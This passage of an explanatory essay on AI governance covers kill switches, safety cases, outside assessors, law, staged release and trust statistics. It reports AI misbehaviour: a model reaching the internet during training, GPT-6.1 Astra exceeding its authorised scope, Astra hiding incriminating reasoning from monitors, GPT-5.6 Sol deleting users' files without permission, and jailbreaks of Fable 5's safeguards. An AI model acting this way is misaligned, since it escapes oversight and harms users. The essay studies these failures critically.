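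The monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But the work stopped only after about two and a half hours, five times the half-hour that the August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models offline, after adding two independent blocks on internet access.

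OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system announced in November, addresses the last part of that delay. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. Once someone cancels the number, the job stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, requests for output fail too.

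The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and in September that decision was the slow part. If the same incident happened again, OpenAI's new rule that work stops automatically when a monitor detects internet access would therefore matter more than the speed of the switch. But an automatic rule only works for events the company can define in advance, such as a model reaching the internet. It is harder to define when a model has learned something it shouldn't.

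OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company dropped the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a release even when the commercial cost is obvious. However, a decision not to release a model publicly doesn't settle whether staff may use it, and a model that exceeds its authority may do more damage on a company's own servers than in a customer's chat window.

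### What a safety case for training contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries in which accidents can kill many people. Along with test results, a safety case needs a claim, such as "this training run cannot cause serious harm outside the research cluster", and reasons why the results support that claim.

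OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover three subjects:

1. Technical safeguards. For OpenAI's current system, these would include the sandbox, the internet block and the monitors, with evidence that each withstands a model as capable as the one in training.
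2. Operational practices. The August deadline for responding to alerts is one example, and Control Room provides the means to carry out a decision to stop.
3. Investigation of misalignment incidents. The company has to find out what happened and whether the failure undermines the case for continuing.

The third subject is easy to neglect, but it keeps the document accurate. If the case depends on the claim that models can't reach the internet and one then does, the developer has lost part of its argument, even if the model did no harm. OpenAI now investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm.

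The layers can also look stronger on paper than they are. The chance that a model escapes without anyone noticing is

$$P(\text{unnoticed escape}) = P(\text{escape}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{escape})$$

A safety case that multiplies two separately measured failure rates needs evidence that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one run out of 100 and monitors miss one bad action in 10. Multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed escape in 1,000 runs. But the monitors' miss rate has to be measured on escapes rather than on bad actions in general, because a model able to defeat the sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If they miss half of such escapes, one run in 200 ends in an unnoticed escape, which is five times the first estimate.

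OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, however, Raj was reporting that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Both statements can be true only if some of the approved documents fall short of a full safety case. The requirement is still useful, because a researcher has to show that somebody considered the risk before the job starts.

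The case for a fast learner should also contain an expiry condition. The developer in the invented example might write that the argument holds while the model solves fewer than 80 tasks with the best available examples, and that training stops for a new review once it reaches 80. The case would then expire when the model changes this much, even before the next scheduled date.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

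Anthropic once made a stronger promise than OpenAI. It committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

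The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. This is a reasonable concern about public release and the race as a whole, but it is much less convincing for internal use. There, the immediate danger comes from the company's own model on its own servers, and a rival's progress doesn't make that model safer. The new condition also removes the promise in a close race, when staff are under the most pressure to cut corners.

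OpenAI also makes an exception for competition, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can check these conditions more easily than a company's opinion of its own lead.

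Companies' actions can differ from their promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic therefore paused some work without having firmly pledged to, but outsiders could not have relied on it doing so.

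*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the companies' rules on who approves a system, as they stood in 2025. Anthropic planned to make an affirmative case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. High-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the directors. At Google DeepMind, when a model reached an alert threshold, a suitable internal body, such as the AGI Safety Council, had to approve a response plan.

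Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research and development. OpenAI requires a review earlier, before any internal deployment of a frontier model outside the sandbox. Google DeepMind's narrower rule saves effort on models that pose little risk, but it works only if the company's tests detect that a model has reached a threshold.

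### Outside assessors and their critics

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms from the announcements:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
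|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal, with a wider study of monitoring not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results on internal-only models |
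| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit of internal use. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Approval for internal use depends on these claims, so independent findings on even two of them would be useful.

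Critics say the access OpenAI gives its assessors falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve the members of the assessors' teams. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise.

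OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Full access would also create risks, since every extra person who can reach unreleased models or security details is another possible source of a leak.

The publication rules give the assessors more independence than the interview rules do. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which would at least show readers where the gaps are.

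Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. According to Mother Jones, the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site and delegated much of its analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The assessors will have much longer, four months, but they will also have far more material to review than a single incident produced.

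As thezvi observes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for internal approval. An assessor might conclude that the alignment tests are excellent without knowing whether a model that failed them went into internal use anyway. Checking that would require the list of models in use, the dates staff gained access, and the signed approvals, which is much less access than an employee has.

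### What the law requires

California sued OpenAI in the same month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, called the Hugging Face breach just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He also accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a count of 80 could mix serious failures with trivial ones. The suit still shows that a company can be sued over what a model does before release.

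California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must review the risks when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law does not give the state power to approve a model before the developer uses it internally.

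The act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Many failures that matter for an internal approval would fall well below those thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes loss of control more broadly, including a model evading its developer's controls. That description would cover the July breach, even though the damage was limited.

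Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the EU's AI Act, on which the code is based, mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Most of these duties may therefore not apply to a model that is never released, such as the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

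## How access is widened outside the developer

Once a developer's own staff are using a model, the developer next decides whether to let outsiders use it. Outsiders bring material and motives that the staff don't have, and some will try to misuse the model. Staged access lets them in gradually, and the developer decides before each stage whether to admit a wider group. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models this way in 2026, with first stages lasting from a few days to about two months.

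### The parts of a stage

A stage has five parts, and the developer can set each of them separately.

1. Who may use the model. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and began with organisations it had vetted through Fairwind, its programme for cyber defenders. Only approved teams had access, and they could not resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.
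2. Which functions are open. A customer may get only a chat window, or also long prompts, software tools, memory and fine-tuning.
3. What the developer monitors. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Stored records make it possible to notice someone who splits a harmful project across many innocent-looking conversations.
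4. What would stop the rollout. In August 2019, before the last stage of its GPT-2 language model, OpenAI named two things that could change its plan: findings from its research partners, and malicious use of the version already released.
5. What the next stage waits for. Google planned to open Argon to subscribers once it was convinced that the model was robust enough, as Schenck (2026) reports in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* lists the work that Google was doing in the meantime, such as preventing misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons and making the model resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material it reads).

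Developers usually say clearly who gets access first, but they are vague about what would stop the rollout or allow the next step. "Robust enough" has no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether Argon met it. If no result would make the developer stop, the stages only set dates for wider access. The developer in the invented case could state its conditions more clearly by saying that access stays with 50 testers until they have tried to teach the model every dangerous subject on a list, and that access narrows again if any of them gets the model to solve more than 80 of the 100 tasks.

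### GPT-2 and the gradient of release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of them:

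| Released | Number of weights | Credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that with a staged release, findings from a smaller model could inform the decision about a larger one, and other people would have time to prepare. Four research groups studied the larger versions early, some under a legal agreement that required a progress update every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

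In November, OpenAI reported that people found GPT-2's text convincing, but that the largest version was only slightly more convincing than the previous one, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. It also cited research from the Middlebury Institute showing that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of text from the largest version, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it thought the field needed standards for studying bias.

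The finding about misuse is limited because OpenAI watched public forums, where it saw people with little technical skill discussing misuse, and acknowledged that it couldn't observe governments or other skilled groups. The last stage also depended less on evidence than the plan suggested. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

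Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics who work on language, some of whom saw the decision to withhold GPT-2 as a bid for media attention. Their suspicion was understandable, since the company that warned about the model's power also benefited from the publicity, a conflict of interest that still exists today.

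Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later arranged the options in six levels, from least to most open:

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and they may not know the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney |
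| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own computers | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also study and reuse the training data and other components | BLOOM |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. The staged level is more a way of moving along the scale than a fixed point on it. At most levels, the developer separately chooses whether to admit everyone or only selected people.

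Selecting users works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can then revoke access. If approved users can download the model, any of them can pass the file to anyone. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days. But more open access makes outside research easier and leaves less power with a few companies.

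Each stage of GPT-2's release put a complete model on the internet, where anyone could fine-tune it and no one could take it back. The 2026 stages mostly widened access to a finished model on the developer's servers, so the developer could still control how people taught it, which is important for a model that learns quickly.

### Opening the ways of teaching a model last

Users can teach a model by fine-tuning it, putting examples in a long prompt, letting it keep notes in memory, or giving it tools that show whether its work succeeded. A developer can allow ordinary use first and open these functions later. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, tentatively suggested a similar approach in *Staged release*. Developers would first release frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, and use that period to find and fix problems.

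The estimates for the invented case show how much each restriction would achieve:

| What users can do | Tasks solved (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ask questions, with no room for worked examples | 12 |
| Add 40 examples to the prompt | 68 |
| Add 320 examples | 79 |
| Also run code | 86 |
| Also fine-tune on 2,000 solutions | 93 |

Withholding fine-tuning alone removes only 7 points. Most of the gain comes from the first 40 examples, which a user can paste into an ordinary prompt. So if a model learns quickly in context, a developer that follows Stein-Perlman's proposal exactly may still release most of the ability on the first day. Fine-tuning still deserves caution because it can also remove a model's refusals.

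Whether a limit on prompt length would help depends on how many examples the model needs to improve. If it still scores near 12 after 30 examples, a limit that allows only 10 would prevent nearly all of the gain. If it reaches 60 after five, a limit short enough to prevent the gain would also stop people from asking about a long email. Memory would also have to be off, or a user could supply five examples a day and have the model keep notes.

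Tools are harder to withhold because customers build their own. One reader raises this problem in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post, and another replies that a developer can prevent some kinds of scaffolding by offering only its own interface, or by limiting and monitoring API requests. Limiting the number of requests also makes it harder to try a task 256 times and keep the one success.

With any of these limits in place, the developer learns less about how the full model behaves. A month of trouble-free use with the teaching functions switched off is evidence about a model that solves 12 tasks, but the developer is about to release one that solves 68. Each new function therefore needs its own tests and its own decision. Stein-Perlman also mentions the alternative of giving fuller access from the start to trusted users, or to a group of untrusted users small enough to watch closely. This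 seems better for a fast learner because the developer can see what the model does after people have taught it.

Stein-Perlman was sceptical of staged release in general. It seemed "superfluous" to him if a developer's tests bring out any dangerous ability, the developer keeps a safety margin in case the tests miss something, its safeguards withstand attack, and it monitors both prompts and fine-tuning data. He added that no company appeared to be doing all of this very well, and that staging would become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

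The argument is sound, but its conditions do not hold for the strongest models of 2026. He also wrote that releases rarely advanced the frontier by much, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run of a cyber test that GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, had always failed. The argument is weaker still for a model that learns quickly, because outsiders may have better examples than the testers did, and even careful tests would then miss part of its ability.

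Access to an open-weight model can't be widened in stages, because publishing the weights opens every function at once. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on data that didn't exist when it was released. For example, Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and the s1 project improved it using a thousand worked solutions that came out the next year.

### The staged releases of 2026

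| Model | Reason for the limits | First outside users | Length of the limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | 11 partner organisations and over 40 others | About two months before the public got a comparable model | Stayed restricted |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US order on national security grounds | The public for Fable 5, vetted organisations for Mythos 5 | Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July | Both returned |
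| GPT-5.6 Sol | US government request over cyber risks | About 20 approved customers | 13 days, from 26 June | Public release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | Selected business customers | A few days, from 3 September | Opened to paying ChatGPT users |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Helping defenders first, and more testing | Vetted cyber defenders and other trusted testers | About two weeks, from 30 September | Opened to paying users and developers |

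Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public to give defenders a head start. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) calls the decision unusual. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the partners include Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

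In June, Anthropic took a different approach with its next model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as TechCentral reports, but Mythos has some of the safeguards removed and only vetted organisations can use it. This gives the public most of the model's usefulness without its most dangerous abilities, provided the safeguards hold. The loss to ordinary users can be small. In the November versions, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered the safeguards.

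Three days after Fable 5 was released, the US government objected to a jailbreak of its safeguards. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it suspended access for everyone. By 26 June, some trusted US organisations could use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Anthropic knew who the Mythos 5 users were, and the government apparently considered that more important than Fable 5's extra safeguards.

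OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, with a similar restriction. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, relays a report that Sam Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* puts the number of approved customers at roughly 20. OpenAI did not think the model crossed its own risk threshold. It said it phased the release partly because customers might get unforeseen results when they combined the model with other tools, which is a good reason to phase the release of a model that learns quickly.

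GPT-6 Astra had the shortest first stage, although OpenAI rated it Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing, so most of the delay came before any customer had access. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI started with business customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, followed by paying ChatGPT subscribers, and had not decided about free users. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the business-only stage was meant to let companies fix their vulnerabilities, but a few days is very little time to do so. The model was in ChatGPT by about 6 September, after what Nerra Network (2026) calls a "messy rollout".

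Instead of a longer first stage, OpenAI relied on controls that continue after release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, and a stricter refusal setting for users flagged as high-risk. In effect, flagged users return to a narrower stage while everyone else keeps full access. The overview also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes misaligned behaviour harder to detect through monitoring.

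Argon's restricted stage ended in mid-October after two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that free users still had no access. Two weeks is short compared with Solaiman's estimate that serious research on a system's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. But thousands of Google's employees were already using Argon when the outside stage began, so Google had more than two weeks' experience with the model.

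Three more releases followed in November. On the 5th, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing. The whole tier got the older GPT-5.6 Cyber the same day, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* says the remaining customers would get GPT-6 Cyber over the coming weeks. Moving each group up one model at a time is sensible because the developer watches a smaller group use each model before a larger group gets it.

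OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes. AISI had finished testing a pre-release version on its hardest cyber range only four days earlier, which left hardly any time to act on a surprising result. Anthropic also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month, again as one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic now has separate verification programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists, so an organisation can qualify for the abilities it needs for its work.

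### What the limited stages revealed

The best-known flaw of the year was discovered after a public release. Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities despite safeguards meant to prevent it, and this discovery prompted the government's order. Amazon's cloud division had been a partner in the Mythos Preview stage two months earlier, but that stage could hardly have exposed the flaw, because it tested how useful the model was to defenders, and the safeguards were developed for a different product.

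The flaw would probably have surfaced anyway. If Amazon started looking when Fable 5 became public, it needed at most three days, and other skilled teams would have been trying too. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber requests "within hours" of testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and that OpenAI says it fixed them before the public launch. The two models' jailbreaks may not have been equally serious, but a few days of testing by people paid to break the safeguards might have spared Anthropic's customers 19 days without the model.

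Other problems take many ordinary users to find. After GPT-5.6 Sol's public release, several people reported that it had deleted their files without permission. An OpenAI employee said such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. If a model wrongly deleted files once in 10,000 tasks on average, 20 early customers running 100 tasks each would have an 18% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A million tasks after public release would produce about 100 cases.

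A stage with 20 selected customers is poorly suited to finding weak safeguards or rare failures. The customers want to get work done, so they don't attack the safeguards, and there are too few of them to run into rare failures. A better sequence would put paid attackers first, then a few thousand varied users with backups and a quick way to report trouble. If the system appears to learn quickly from a few examples, the attackers should also bring their own worked examples.

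*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard* suggests making the Mythos Preview process a standard first step for new models. It credits that process with showing people in advance how sharply the model's cyber abilities had risen. This is a benefit, but it came at least partly from Anthropic's published tests, and any company could publish similar tests before an ordinary release. Restricted access adds time for defenders to use the model before attackers can.

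### Who chooses the first users

Altman accepted extensive safety testing of GPT-5.6 but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Accounts of the government's role differ. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration approved the partners, while TechCentral reported that OpenAI vetted them and shared their details with the authorities. OpenAI complied with the request but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

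The formal rules were milder. An executive order that Donald Trump signed in June set up a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days. Reports differ on whether the review comes before public release or before even trusted partners get the model. In the second case, the government sees the model before any outside customer can report a problem with it. Although the review was voluntary, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree to it, because Anthropic had lost its newest products overnight two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

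The case for government involvement is that officials may know about threats a company doesn't, and that a company choosing its own early users will tend to favour large customers. But officials may also reward allies or punish critics. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted Fable 5, and the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk. Even if the administration acted in good faith, outsiders had little reason to assume so.

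*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had proposed addressing both problems with a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. The board would admit a wider range of users, and auditors would not have to fear losing access over an unflattering finding. No such board chose the early users of these models. By the end of June, the government was reportedly working on common standards, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency were expected to help set. Published criteria would leave much less room for favouritism, even if officials still made the decision.

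Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in his industry believed the Fable 5 restriction had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic likewise called the jailbreak narrow.

Stamos compared the model with what attackers could already get, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to withdraw it. The government could reply that a narrow jailbreak may lead to broader ones, or that it had information it couldn't share. Anthropic later built a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts, so the episode led to some improvement. But these points would justify asking for a repair more readily than cutting off every user. On the public evidence, Stamos had the better argument.

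Much of the burden of staged release falls on defenders and researchers outside the first group. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers about limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders. They say attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, without applying to anyone. Academic researchers have a related problem, since a company is unlikely to admit its critics quickly.

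OpenAI can reply that attackers would apply too if approval were easy, and that GPT-6 Cyber's extra identity checks and monitoring are meant to keep them out. The developer should judge its vetting by how long honest applicants wait as well as by how many dishonest ones it stops, because a hospital's security team gains nothing from the head start if it gets access after attackers have a similar tool.

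### How much time a delay can buy

A delay is useful only until attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. If a restricted stage lasts $T$ months and open-weight models are $L$ months behind, the most time it can gain is

$$\text{time gained} = \min(T, L)$$

$L$ is roughly four months, so a two-week stage gains half a month and a nine-month stage like GPT-2's gains four months. The other five months of the longer stage add nothing for this purpose.

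The four-month figure is uncertain and varies between abilities. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model launched in July, narrowed the gap with American models but generally did not match Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only weeks earlier. Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to complete AISI's hardest cyber range during 2027, which would put them about 4 to 16 months behind GPT-6 Astra on that ability.

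Even a short head start can help defenders who use it. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Once everyone has installed the repairs, attackers with an equally good model can't use those flaws. But installation is often slow. If a hospital takes three months to update its computers, a two-week stage ends well before it has installed the repairs.

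The formula also assumes that attackers get the ability as soon as the stage ends. If the safeguards on a model like Fable hold, attackers don't get it then, and defenders have the full four months however short the first stage was. Good safeguards can therefore give defenders more time than a longer delay would, which partly excuses OpenAI's delay of only a few days with Astra. But if the safeguards fail in the first week, defenders lose most of that time.

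Wide release may also help competitors catch up sooner, because they can train their own models on a public model's answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to extract the model's abilities. Copying on that scale is much harder to hide when release is restricted to known users.

When a model learns quickly, both access to it and the material that teaches it can spread. If a customer publishes 40 examples that raise the model's score from 12 to 68, other people can try them on any open-weight model that also learns well from prompts. The developer cannot recall the examples, even though it can suspend its own model within minutes.

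## How much good behaviour justifies more trust

When a stage of a rollout goes a month without trouble, people soon cite that record as a reason to give the model more freedom. Their argument often mixes the claim that the model can do the work with the claim that it rarely does anything disastrous. A few dozen cases can support the first claim, but the second may need thousands.

In the invented case, the model solved 68 of 100 unseen tasks with 40 examples in its prompt. The margin of error on 100 tasks is about 9 points either way, so the true figure is probably between 59% and 77%, which is precise enough for most decisions. If the model also got through those 100 tasks without wrongly deleting a file, that would be very little evidence that it is safe to leave alone with the files, because a model that wrongly deletes a file once in 200 tasks on average would have a 61% chance of producing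 the same clean record.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails badly in each task with probability $p$, and one task has no effect on the next. The chance of $n$ tasks without a bad failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find out how high $p$ could plausibly be after a clean run, look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

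$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate at or above this limit would get through all $n$ trials without a failure at most one time in 20. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

If one trial fails, the tester calculates the probability of at most one failure in $n$ trials, which for a small failure rate $p$ is about $e^{-np}(1+np)$. This equals 0.05 when $np$ is about 4.74, so it takes about 4,700 trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

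| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A strict test also rejects some good models. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, a model that fails once in 10,000 is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Running 4,700 trials and allowing one failure reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting it to 8%.

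The tester has to choose between these plans before starting. A team that plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700 has given the model a second chance to pass. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass at one of the two stages about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. Each further extension would raise that figure.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

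Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to assess that risk. Assessing the risk of death would take much longer. Likewise, testers of a language model will learn about clumsy mistakes much sooner than about catastrophic ones.

### What a clean record predicts

A limit on the failure rate doesn't directly answer the question a manager is likely to ask, which is whether the next few months will also go well. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered it for software that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. If the observer started with no idea of the failure rate $\lambda$, the clean run leaves a spread of possible rates, with weights $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. At any one of those rates, the chance of running for a further time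 $t$ without failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over the rates gives

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of doing the same for another 1,000.

This result is consistent with the rule of three, though it seems much less reassuring. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But it could easily be 1 in 4,000, and at that rate the next 3,000 tasks would more likely than not include at least one failure.

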